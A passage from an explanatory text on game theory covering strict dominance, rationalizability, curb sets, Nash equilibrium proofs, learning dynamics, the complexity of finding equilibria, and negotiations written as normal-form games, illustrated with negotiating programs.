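If Middle's payoff were 2 in both columns, its point would lie beyond the edge, and Middle would be a best response whenever q is between 1/3 and 2/3, though not when the opponent is certain to play Left or certain to play Right. Similarly, a cautious negotiating program can be the best choice when the opponent is uncertain without being the best choice against any particular opponent it might meet. In this changed game, Top and Bottom are each a best response for some values of q, but never for the same value. The half-half mixture of the two is never a best response, because its payoff is 1.5 and Middle's is 2.

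For two players, the connection between the two concepts is exact: **an action is never a best response if and only if it is strictly dominated.**

If a mixture m gives a higher payoff than action a* against each of the opponent's actions, then a* is never a best response, because m also has a higher expected payoff whatever probabilities the opponent uses.

The other direction requires finding a dominating mixture when all we know is that a* always has some better alternative, possibly a different one for each opponent's strategy. The usual proof constructs an artificial zero-sum game. Let

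D(m, q) = u(m, q) − u(a*, q)

be the amount by which the player gains from using m instead of a* when the opponent uses the mixed strategy q. In the artificial game the player tries to make D large and the opponent tries to make it small. Von Neumann's 1928 theorem on zero-sum games, known as the minimax theorem, gives

min_q max_m D(m, q) = max_m min_q D(m, q).

The left side is the smallest regret that a* can have against any strategy of the opponent. If a* is never a best response, its regret is positive for every q. Regret is continuous in q and the set of mixed strategies is closed and bounded, so the smallest regret, v, is attained and is positive. By the theorem, the right side also equals v, so a single mixture m earns at least v more than a* against every q. This includes each of the opponent's actions, so m strictly dominates a*.

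In the example, Middle's regret is smallest at q = 1/2, where it is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. An equal mixture of Top and Bottom beats Middle by 0.5 in each column, and no mixture guarantees a larger margin.

The statistician Abraham Wald found a related result in the 1940s, in work connecting statistical inference to game theory. Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984) brought the equivalence into game theory proper. According to Battigalli, Pearce was not the first to discover it, but nobody had to rediscover it after him.

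The equivalence does not extend to weak dominance, in which the alternative is never worse and sometimes better. One of Battigalli's examples includes a row that pays 4 and 1 and another that pays 4 and 0. The first weakly dominates the second, but both earn 4 against Left, the highest payoff available there. The weakly dominated row is therefore a best response for a player who is certain of Left, but not for a player who has any doubt.

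### Three players and independent beliefs

With more than two players, the result depends on what a player may believe about the others. The proof still works if one treats the opponents as a single opponent who can choose any probability distribution over their joint actions. But this allows correlated beliefs, in which one opponent's action carries information about another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* notes that the general theorem requires such beliefs.

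A game in Dean's *Homework 1* shows what goes wrong without them. Player 1 chooses Up or Down, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses one of four matrices. Dean leaves one of player 3's payoffs unspecified, and here it is 6.

| Players 1 and 2 | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 | Matrix 3 | Matrix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Down, Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
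| Down, Right | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose player 3 believes that the others will choose either Up and Left or Down and Right, each with probability one half. Player 3's expected payoff is then 6 from matrix 2, 5 from matrix 1 or matrix 3, and 4 from matrix 4. Matrix 2 is the best response to this belief, so no mixture can strictly dominate it.

Now suppose player 3 must treat the other two choices as independent. Let A be the probability of Up and Left, and B the probability of Down and Right. For matrix 2 to do as well as matrix 4, A + B must be at least 2/3. For it to do as well as matrices 1 and 3, neither A nor B can be more than one and a half times the other. Together, these conditions mean that AB must be at least 0.4 × 0.6 × (2/3)², or about 0.107. But if player 1 chooses Up with probability r and player 2 independently chooses Left with probability s, then AB equals r(1 − r) × s(1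 − s), which is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. Matrix 2 is therefore never a best response to independent beliefs, even though nothing strictly dominates it.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, requires beliefs to be independent, on the grounds that the players choose separately and cannot affect one another. Bernheim argues that any communication between them should be part of the game. This is a convincing account of how the players choose, but a less convincing reason to restrict what an outsider may believe about them. Suppose a manufacturer negotiates with two bakeries and knows that both bought their programs from the same supplier, but not whether the supplier sells a stubborn program or a flexible one. Neither bakery's program affects the other, but the manufacturer's beliefs about them should be correlated, because it is unsure which kind the supplier sells and should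 expect either two stubborn programs or two flexible ones.

### Rationalizability

A player who knows that the opponent is rational can rule out beliefs in which the opponent uses an action that is never a best response. Some of the player's own actions may then have no belief that justifies them, and an opponent who can follow this reasoning can rule those out too. Bernheim and Pearce independently introduced the resulting concept, rationalizability, in 1984.

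The procedure for finding the rationalizable actions starts with all the actions of every player. Each round keeps only the actions that are best responses to some belief about the actions the others had left after the previous round. In a finite game this process must stop, and the actions that remain are rationalizable. Each is a best response to a belief about the others' actions, which are themselves best responses to some beliefs, and so on. Bernheim derives the concept from the premises that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events and maximize expected utility, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

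Bernheim illustrates it with a game in which player A chooses a row and player B a column.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **a2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **a3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| **a4** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

The first round eliminates b4 because a half-half mixture of b1 and b3 earns B 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0 against the four rows, while b4 earns 1, 1, 1 and −1. The second round eliminates a4, which was attractive only because it gives A 10 against b4. The process then stops. The actions a2 and b2 are best responses to each other and form the game's only Nash equilibrium. The corner actions form a cycle of best responses, in which a1 is best against b3, b3 against a3, a3 against b1, and b1 against a1.

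So A can choose a1 rationally, although no equilibrium of the game includes it. A expects b3, supposes that B expects a3, supposes that B thinks A expects b1, and so on indefinitely around the cycle. These beliefs are consistent with one another but need not be correct. Bernheim's main argument against treating equilibrium as a consequence of rationality is that players who choose without seeing each other's choices can respond only to what they expect, and rationality does not guarantee that their expectations will match.

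Bernheim adds that if both players keep to their corner actions and are equally likely to outguess each other, each expects 3.5, compared with 3 in equilibrium. But each player would then have an incentive to deviate. Against an even mixture of b1 and b3, A earns 3.5 from either corner action and 5 from a2, and B would likewise gain by switching to b2.

For two players, the rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions. With three or more players and independent beliefs, the set of rationalizable actions can be smaller, for the same reason that Dean's matrix 2 fails. How much rationalizability rules out varies greatly between games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defecting is rationalizable, but in the Battle of the Sexes, every action is. The row player can therefore go to the concert and the column player to the match, each expecting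 the other to give way, and both get 0 even though neither reasoned badly.

Even clearly poor choices can be rationalizable. Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is never worse than naming any other number and is sometimes better. Yet naming 50 is a best response to 51, which is a best response to 52, and so on, so every positive integer is rationalizable. Bernheim thinks that naming 50 is not strictly irrational for someone who is certain the opponent will name 51, but that such certainty is implausible. He therefore also considers a stricter version of rationalizability, in which players must assign at least a tiny probability to every action.

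Few people would carry out this reasoning for many steps, and a simple program would not carry it out at all. Bernheim shows that players can reach similar results by a much cruder method, repeatedly choosing a best response to each other's last move. In a finite game, such players eventually use only rationalizable actions, but they need not reach equilibrium. Starting from a1 and b1 in Bernheim's game, they move to a3 and b1, then a3 and b3, then a1 and b3, and back to the start. Each player wins 7 in half the rounds and averages 3.5.

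### Sets of strategies that justify or contain their best responses

The best-response set BR_i(m_−i) is defined for a single player i and a particular choice of strategies m_−i by the other players. Two concepts with similar names are defined for a block of actions that contains some actions for each player.

A block has Pearce's best-response property if every action in it is a best response to some belief that the others will stay within the block. Basu and Weibull use the converse condition, calling a block closed under rational behaviour, or "curb", if it contains every best response to every such belief. A player who expects the others to stay within a curb block therefore has no reason to leave it. Basu and Weibull call a curb block "tight" if it also has Pearce's property. Bernheim's game contains examples of each combination of the two conditions.

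| Block | Every action is a best response to a belief within the block | Contains every best response to beliefs within the block |
|---|---|---|
| a2 and b2 | yes | yes |
| a1, a3 and b1, b3 | yes | no |
| a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3 | yes | yes |
| all eight actions | no | yes |

The four corner actions justify one another, so their block has the best-response property. The block is not curb, because a2 is the best response to an even mixture of b1 and b3. The block of all eight actions is curb, because no actions lie outside it, but b4 has no justification. The rationalizable actions form the largest tight curb block, which has six actions here. In the Battle of the Sexes, Basu and Weibull find three curb blocks: both players going to the concert, both going to the match, and the whole game.

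They introduced these blocks because the actions used in an equilibrium can be a poor guide to what players might reasonably do. One of their examples has a single Nash equilibrium.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 2 | 0, 3 |

In that equilibrium the row player uses Top with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3, and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/4. Top and Middle each earn 1.75, while Bottom earns 1.5. But the column player is indifferent between Left and Right, so has no reason to choose Left with probability exactly 1/4. If the row player thinks the probability of Left is above 1/3, Bottom becomes the only best response. Because Bottom is so easy to justify, Basu and Weibull see no good reason to exclude it, even if the players have talked beforehand. The only curb block in this game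 contains every strategy of both players.

Every curb block contains all the actions used in at least one Nash equilibrium. The games Basu and Weibull study always have a minimal curb block, meaning one with no other curb block inside it. Players who talk before a game but cannot agree on a single profile might agree on a curb block, which need not be minimal. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, Basu and Weibull consider the whole game a plausible agreement for a couple who cannot settle on either event.

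The difference between the two conditions also matters for programs that learn from one another. In Bernheim's game, two programs that respond only to the last move can cycle among the four corner cells forever. Suppose A's program then starts responding to how often B has used each action. It will find that b1 and b3 each occur about half the time and switch to a2, leaving the block while B's program is still inside it. Action a2 earns 5 until B's program responds with b2. This cannot happen in a curb block, because any program that responds optimally to a belief about the others' actions in the block will stay in the block.

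## Nash equilibrium: strategies that are best responses to each other

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. In symbols, the profile m is an equilibrium if m_i is in BR_i(m_−i) for every player i. Every player's regret is then zero, so a player who learned the others' strategies in advance would have no reason to change its own. If every player's regret is at most ε, the profile is an ε-equilibrium.

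A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player could earn more by switching to any one of its actions while the others keep their strategies. A profile can meet this condition even if all the players would gain by changing together.

### Equilibria of the three example games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is each suspect's only best response whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If both suspects keep silent, each has a regret of 2.

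The Battle of the Sexes has three equilibria. In two of them, the couple goes to the same event for certain. In the third, the row player goes to the concert with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3. Each player then expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 a player gets when both attend the other's favourite event. The probability that they go to the same event is only 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

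A player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on the other player's payoffs, because they must make the other player indifferent. Suppose the row player comes to enjoy the concert more, so that going together is worth 5 instead of 2. The column player's payoffs have not changed, so the row player still goes to the concert with probability 2/3. The column player's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/6, the solution to 5q = 1 − q, which would be an odd reaction in a real couple.

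Paper-Scissors-Rock has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the loser in any cell would do better by switching, and after a draw either player would. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. To see why there is no other, suppose that the row player never plays Rock. Scissors then earns the column player more than Paper does, so the column player never plays Paper. Against Scissors and Rock alone, Rock earns the row player more than Scissors does, so the row player never plays Scissors either and must always play Paper. The column player then always plays Scissors, to which the row player's only best response is Rock, contrary to the assumption. The same argument works for any other unused action and for the column player. Both players therefore use all three actions, and only equal probabilities make the opponent indifferent among them.

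### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, using a theorem that the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani had published in 1941. The proof combines the players' best-response correspondences into one:

BR(m) = BR_1(m_−1) × … × BR_n(m_−n)

The set BR(m) contains every profile in which each player uses a best response to m. A profile m is a Nash equilibrium exactly when m is in BR(m), so the equilibria are the fixed points of the correspondence BR.

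Kakutani's theorem concerns a correspondence F that assigns a subset of a set X to each point of X. X must be non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If every F(x) is non-empty and convex, and F has a closed graph, then some x is in F(x). The proof checks these conditions for BR one at a time.

1. **The set of profiles.** X is the set of all profiles of mixed strategies, which is a product of simplices. It is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. Without mixing, X would be a set of isolated points, which is not convex if any player has more than one action.
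2. **Non-empty values.** In a finite game, every player has at least one best response to m_−i, so BR(m) has at least one member.
3. **Convex values.** Any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, so BR_i(m_−i) is convex. A product of convex sets is convex.
4. **Closed graph.** Each player's best-response correspondence has a closed graph, because expected utility is continuous, and so BR has one too.
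5. **Fixed point.** By Kakutani's theorem, some profile m is in BR(m), and it is an equilibrium.

Games with infinitely many actions may have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a positive integer and the higher number wins, with a coin toss to break ties. Against any mixed strategy, a player can bring its probability of winning as close to 1 as it likes by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

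In 1951 Nash published a second proof, which uses a continuous function instead of a correspondence. If an action would earn more than the player's current mixture, the function adds the difference to that action's weight. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose again that the row player in Paper-Scissors-Rock plays 40% Paper and 60% Scissors, while the column player plays 20% Scissors and 80% Rock. The row player's mixture earns 0.76, and Paper would earn 0.84 more and Rock 0.44 more. The new weights are 1.24 for Paper, 0.6 for Scissors and 0.44 for Rock, which rescale to 54.4%, 26.3% and 19.3%.

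A profile that this function leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium. Every mixture contains at least one action that earns no more than the mixture's average, and the function gives that action no extra weight. If any other action got extra weight, rescaling would lower the first action's probability and change the profile. So in an unchanged profile, no action earns more than the player's current mixture, and every player's regret is zero. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a profile exists, because the function is continuous.

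### Must rational players choose the only equilibrium?

De Jonge argues that rational players will play a game's equilibrium if it has only one. To support this, De Jonge supposes that the players have provisionally settled on a profile that is not an equilibrium. At least one of them would do better to change its choice, which may give another player a reason to change too. These revisions can stop only at an equilibrium, so players who think this through before committing should choose the equilibrium.

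This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each suspect switches to defecting and stays there. But although revisions can stop only at an equilibrium, they may never stop. In Bernheim's four-by-four game, players who take turns choosing a best response can cycle through the corner cells forever and never reach the only equilibrium. Rationality alone does not determine which revision rule the players should imagine, and a thoughtful player who notices the cycle and chooses a2 is using a different rule. Even common knowledge of rationality implies only that players choose rationalizable actions, of which this game has six.

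Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis contains a different argument. Suppose a theory of rational play makes a single prediction for each game, and the players can work out what it is. If the prediction were not an equilibrium, some player who expected the others to follow it would do something else, and the prediction would be wrong. This is a good argument that a unique, publicly known prediction must be an equilibrium, but it assumes that rationality yields a unique prediction, which Bernheim disputes.

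In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions its conjecture. They show that in a two-player game, the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture.

The proof starts with any action b of player 2 to which player 1's conjecture gives positive probability. Player 1 knows that player 2 is rational and knows player 2's conjecture, so b must be a best response to that conjecture. The same holds, with the roles reversed, for every action that player 2 thinks player 1 might choose. Each conjecture is therefore a mixture of best responses to the other, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

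The players' beliefs form this equilibrium, but their actions may not. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose the row player thinks the column player will go to the concert with probability 1/3, the column player thinks the row player will go there with probability 2/3, and each knows the other's belief. Both are then indifferent between the two events, so the row player might go to the match while the column player goes to the concert. To guarantee that the actions form an equilibrium, Aumann and Brandenburger instead require each player to be rational and to know what the other will do.

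The conditions are much stronger with three or more players. The players must start from common prior probabilities, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, but their payoffs and rationality need only be known to all of them. One reason is that players 1 and 2 might otherwise disagree about what player 3 will do, so no single mixed strategy for player 3 could represent both beliefs.

Bernheim's cycle fails the condition on conjectures. If A chooses a1 because it expects b3, it must suppose that B expects a3. If B knew A's conjecture, B would expect a1 instead. Players might know one another's conjectures because they have agreed on a profile, share a convention, or have seen many earlier games. Two teams that write negotiating programs separately may have none of these sources of knowledge.

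People often fail to play a unique equilibrium even when repeated deletion of dominated actions leads to it. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel asked people to name a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, but the average first guess was about 37. A guess of 0 would have been well below the target of about 24.

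### What happens when players keep revising

In best-response dynamics, players revise their actions, each choosing a best response to the others' latest actions. In Paper-Scissors-Rock, for example, the row player might start with Paper and the column player with Rock, with the losing player always moving next. Each move turns the mover's loss into a win that lasts until the opponent's next move. The column player switches to Scissors, the row player to Rock, the column player to Paper, the row player to Scissors, the column player to Rock and the row player to Paper, which returns both to their starting actions after six moves.

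The order of moves can matter. If the couple in the Battle of the Sexes starts at different events and only one player switches to a best response, they meet and stay together. If both switch at once, they swap events and miss each other again, and this continues for as long as they keep switching simultaneously.

In a potential game, revision one player at a time always ends at an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the general concept in 1996, required a single function P of the action profile that tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes its action, P must change by exactly as much as that player's utility. The Battle of the Sexes has such a function:

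| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2 | 1 |
| **Match** | 0 | 2 |

If the column player is at the concert, for example, the row player gains 2 by moving there from the match, and P rises by 2. Every change that benefits the player who makes it raises P. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so P cannot rise forever. When no player can raise it, the profile is an equilibrium. Paper-Scissors-Rock has no potential function, because such a function would have to rise six times and end at its starting value.

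In 1973, Robert Rosenthal showed that games have potential functions if players choose among shared routes or resources and the cost of each to a user depends only on how many players use it. But in large games of this kind, the number of revisions can grow exponentially.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed as a way to solve games, each player chooses a best response in every round to the frequencies with which the others have used their actions so far. Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that in two-player zero-sum games, these frequencies converge to equilibrium strategies. In Paper-Scissors-Rock, they approach one third each. But a player's next move is still predictable, so an opponent who knows the rule and the history can win every round.

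Convergence of the frequencies also does not determine what the players earn. Suppose the couple uses fictitious play, and each chooses their favourite event in the first round and whenever they are indifferent. In round 1 the row player goes to the concert and the column player to the match. In round 2 each tries to join the other, and they miss each other again. By round 3 each has seen the other at both events equally often, so they return to their favourites. This sequence of three rounds repeats. The row player goes to the concert two thirds of the time and the column player one third, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they never meet, so both get 0 in every round.

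Shapley showed in 1964 that in general-sum games the frequencies themselves may not converge. In a simple version of his counterexample, the row player wants to match the column player's position, while the column player wants to be one position ahead.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

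In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3. Suppose fictitious play starts at Top and Left, and that an indifferent player repeats its last action. The players stay there for 1 round, then at Top and Centre for 2, Middle and Centre for 4, Middle and Right for 7, Bottom and Right for 12, and Bottom and Left for 19. They return to Top and Left for 29 rounds and continue around the cycle. Each stay ends only when a new action has overtaken the most frequent old one, so the stays keep getting longer, eventually by about 47% each time. The action frequencies therefore swing back and forth forever. The players avoid the three cells that pay 0, 0, so their payoffs add up to 1 in every round, compared with an expected total of 2/3 in equilibrium.

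Some other learning rules have better guarantees, but for correlated equilibrium, a weaker target than Nash equilibrium. If each player learns to avoid regret over every systematic replacement of one action by another, the joint frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. No comparable rule is known for Nash equilibria in general. In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) asked whether the obstacle is the geometry of games or the difficulty of computation. Earlier impossibility results relied on degenerate games, which have special coincidences among their payoffs. Biggar and colleagues prove that dynamics that always converge to Nash equilibria exist for all nondegenerate games, but that computing them is probably intractable. They conjecture that an efficient dynamic of this kind would give fast solutions to a whole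 class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

### Finding an equilibrium

To find the pure equilibria of a two-player game, one marks the row player's highest payoff in each column and the column player's highest payoff in each row, including ties. A cell with both marks is an equilibrium. A computer can do this quickly even for a large table, but the method does not find mixed equilibria.

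Support enumeration finds mixed-strategy equilibria as well as pure ones. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. For each possible pair of supports, the method searches for probabilities that make each player indifferent among the actions in their own support, then checks that no unused action would earn more. Basu and Weibull's three-by-two game illustrates the method.

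| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 2 | 0, 3 |

No cell has both marks. In any equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game, both supports have the same size, so the remaining candidates combine Left and Right with two of the three rows. Let q be the probability of Left.

| Row player's support | Result |
|---|---|
| Top and Bottom | Right always earns the column player 1 more than Left, so it would not mix. |
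| Middle and Bottom | The row player is indifferent at q = 2/7, where each row earns 12/7. Top would earn 13/7. |
| Top and Middle | The row player is indifferent at q = 1/4, where each row earns 7/4. Bottom would earn only 3/2. |

Only Top and Middle remain. If the row player plays Top with probability p, the column player's expected payoff is 3 − 2p from Left and 1 + p from Right. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the row player completes the equilibrium by playing Top with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3.

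For one pair of supports in a two-player game, this involves only linear equations and inequalities, but the number of pairs grows quickly. If each player has ten actions, there are 184,755 pairs of equal size, and with twenty actions each there are about 138 billion.

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a method in 1964 that follows a path to an equilibrium instead of trying every pair. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The Lemke–Howson algorithm picks one action and allows it to break this rule, while all the others continue to obey it. Here is the path in the same game if Top is the exception:

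1. The row player starts with Top. The column player's best response is Right.
2. The column player uses Right. The row player's best response is now Middle.
3. The row player moves probability from Top to Middle until Left becomes as good as Right for the column player. This happens when Middle has probability 1/3.
4. The column player moves probability from Right to Left until Top becomes as good as Middle for the row player. This happens at q = 1/4.

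Top is now a best response, so every action satisfies the rule and the players are in equilibrium. In a nondegenerate game, each point on the path has exactly one way forward and one way back, so the path can never revisit a point. It must end at an equilibrium, which gives another proof of Nash's theorem for these games.

The paths also show that a nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria, because each path has two ends and every end is an equilibrium except the artificial starting point where nobody uses any action. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes a related way to tell equilibria apart, by an index of +1 or −1. The two ends of a path have opposite signs, and the indices of all the equilibria add up to +1. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has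 −1. An isolated equilibrium with index −1 cannot be asymptotically stable under a broad family of learning dynamics, so players who start slightly away from it will not reliably return.

Lemke–Howson is often fast, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel have constructed games in which its paths are exponentially long, whichever action is the exception. Equilibria are much easier to find in two-player constant-sum games. In these games, an equilibrium strategy is one with the highest guaranteed payoff, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find it efficiently.

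### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most a fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such algorithms. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The usual evidence that a problem is hard is that it is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

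NP-completeness is a poor fit for the problem of finding an equilibrium, because one always exists. However, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified payoff.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced several classes of problems that are guaranteed to have solutions in 1994, including PPAD. The problem that defines PPAD concerns a huge network of one-way links, in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. Given a point with a link out but none in, the task is to find another end of a path. Another end must exist because the path from the given point has to stop somewhere, but following it could take exponentially many steps. Lemke–Howson paths have this structure. In a lecture at MIT, Daskalakis motivates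 the class with Nash's theorem, Brouwer's theorem and Sperner's lemma. Sperner's lemma concerns coloured triangles and can be proved by following a path from triangle to triangle.

Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas proved that the problem remains PPAD-complete even for symmetric two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), versions of market equilibrium, fair division and auction problems are also PPAD-complete.

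With three players, the indifference conditions contain products of different opponents' probabilities, so an equilibrium may require irrational numbers. Computing one exactly is complete for another class, FIXP, which consists of problems that reduce to finding exact fixed points of functions built from basic arithmetic. Requiring a particular kind of equilibrium can also make the two-player problem harder. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for PPADS, which contains PPAD and may be larger.

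Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because a computer can check an equilibrium of a two-player game in polynomial time, and if P = NP, it could also find one in polynomial time. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

There has been more progress on approximate equilibria. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with n actions each has an ε-equilibrium in which each player draws evenly from a short list of actions, which may contain repeats. For a fixed ε, the list's length grows only with log n, so trying every list takes about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Aviad Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing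 approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) proved that for some fixed ε no algorithm can do substantially better, assuming that PPAD's path problem takes close to exponential time.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that in games with many players, it is hard to find even a very rough equilibrium, in which all but a few players have very little incentive to deviate. OpenAI proved this conjecture in October 2026, in a release that solved 372 major open problems according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that the hard games are only slightly larger than the path problems they encode, so the encoding loses little of the difficulty. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium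 with Constantly Many Players* (2026) extends Rubinstein's lower bound to every fixed ε below 1, for games where the number of players is a constant that depends on the required accuracy.

These lower bounds on running time depend on the assumption about PPAD, and a similar assumption failed in the same month. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm that reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to roughly n log log n/√(log n). This does not disprove the hypothesis for PPAD. Even an equally small saving for PPAD would leave Rubinstein's bound in place, because it already allows for a slightly smaller exponent.

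These hardness results concern the hardest games of a given size. When two players each choose among ten negotiating programs, a computer can check every pair of supports in seconds, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm is usually practical for much larger tables.

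## A negotiation written as a normal-form game

The simplest way to write a negotiation as a normal-form game is to give each side a single move. In the demand game, which John Nash described in 1953, two players each demand part of a sum of money without seeing the other's demand. If the sum covers both demands, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

### Dividing ten coins

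Suppose there are ten coins, each player can demand any whole number from 0 to 10, and a player's utility is the number of coins it gets. If the column player demands x < 10 coins, the row player's only best response is to demand 10 − x. A smaller demand leaves coins unclaimed, and a larger one gives both players nothing. If the column player demands all ten, the row player gets nothing whatever it does, so all eleven of its actions are best responses.

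The pure equilibria follow from these two facts.

- If neither player demands 10, each demand has to equal ten minus the other. This gives nine equilibria, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1.
- If the row player demands 10, any reply is a best response for the column player. But 10 is a best response for the row player only if the column player demands 0 or 10. This gives two equilibria, 10 and 0, and 10 and 10.
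- If only the column player demands 10, the same reasoning gives one more, 0 and 10.

In eleven of these twelve equilibria, the players divide all the coins. In the twelfth, both demand everything and get nothing. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own demand, although both would prefer any of the nine divisions that give each player something.

Another objection to the twelfth equilibrium is that it disappears when weakly dominated demands are removed. Demanding 0 never earns anything, so every other demand weakly dominates it. Once 0 is removed, demanding 10 never earns anything either. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, use the game to test bargaining programs and allow only demands from 1 to q − 1 when there are q units to divide. With ten coins, this leaves only the nine divisions that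 give each player at least one coin.

The game also has mixed equilibria, in which the players sometimes fail to agree. In one of them, each player demands 3 coins with probability 3/7 and 7 coins with probability 4/7. A demand of 3 always succeeds. A demand of 7 succeeds only if the other player demands 3, so it earns 7 × 3/7 = 3 on average. Demands of 4, 5 or 6 succeed just as often as a demand of 7 but earn less, so neither player can improve on its mixture. Both players demand 7 and get nothing with probability 16/49, or about a third of the time.

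### Whole plans as actions

In the alternating offers protocol, each side can respond to the other's proposals, so the actions of its normal form are complete plans.

Suppose there are three possible offers, A, B and C. Agent 1 proposes one. Agent 2 either accepts it or makes a counteroffer, which can be any of the three. Agent 1 then accepts or rejects the counteroffer, and a rejection ends the talks without agreement.

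Agent 2's plan includes a response to each of the three opening offers. There are four possible responses, so agent 2 has 4³ = 64 plans. Agent 1's plan includes an opening offer and a decision for every combination of opening offer and counteroffer. There are nine combinations with two possible decisions each, so agent 1 has 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 plans. The payoff matrix is therefore 1,536 by 64.

Many of the matrix's rows are identical. If agent 1 opens with A, it never has to respond to a counteroffer that follows B or C. Two plans that open with A and differ only in the six decisions about those counteroffers therefore lead to the same outcome against every plan of agent 2. Without these duplicates, agent 1 chooses an opening offer and makes three decisions, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 plans and a 24 by 64 matrix.

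One cell of this matrix might combine these two plans:

- Agent 1 opens with A, and accepts a counteroffer of B or C but not A.
- Agent 2 accepts C, counters A with B, and counters B with C.

The agents then agree on B after three moves. The talks can end in only 21 ways, 3 by acceptance of the opening offer and 18 after a counteroffer, so most of the matrix's 1,536 cells are duplicates.

Nash's theorem applies to this matrix, as it does to that of any negotiation with finitely many offers and moves, but the matrix soon becomes too large to write down as offers or moves are added. With the six offers in the bakery's negotiation for an oven, three moves give one agent 384 plans and the other 7⁶ = 117,649, even without duplicates. With three offers, adding a fourth move increases agent 2's plans from 64 to 15,625. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the payoff matrix can therefore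 still be impractical for a negotiation.

### Many possible agreements in equilibrium

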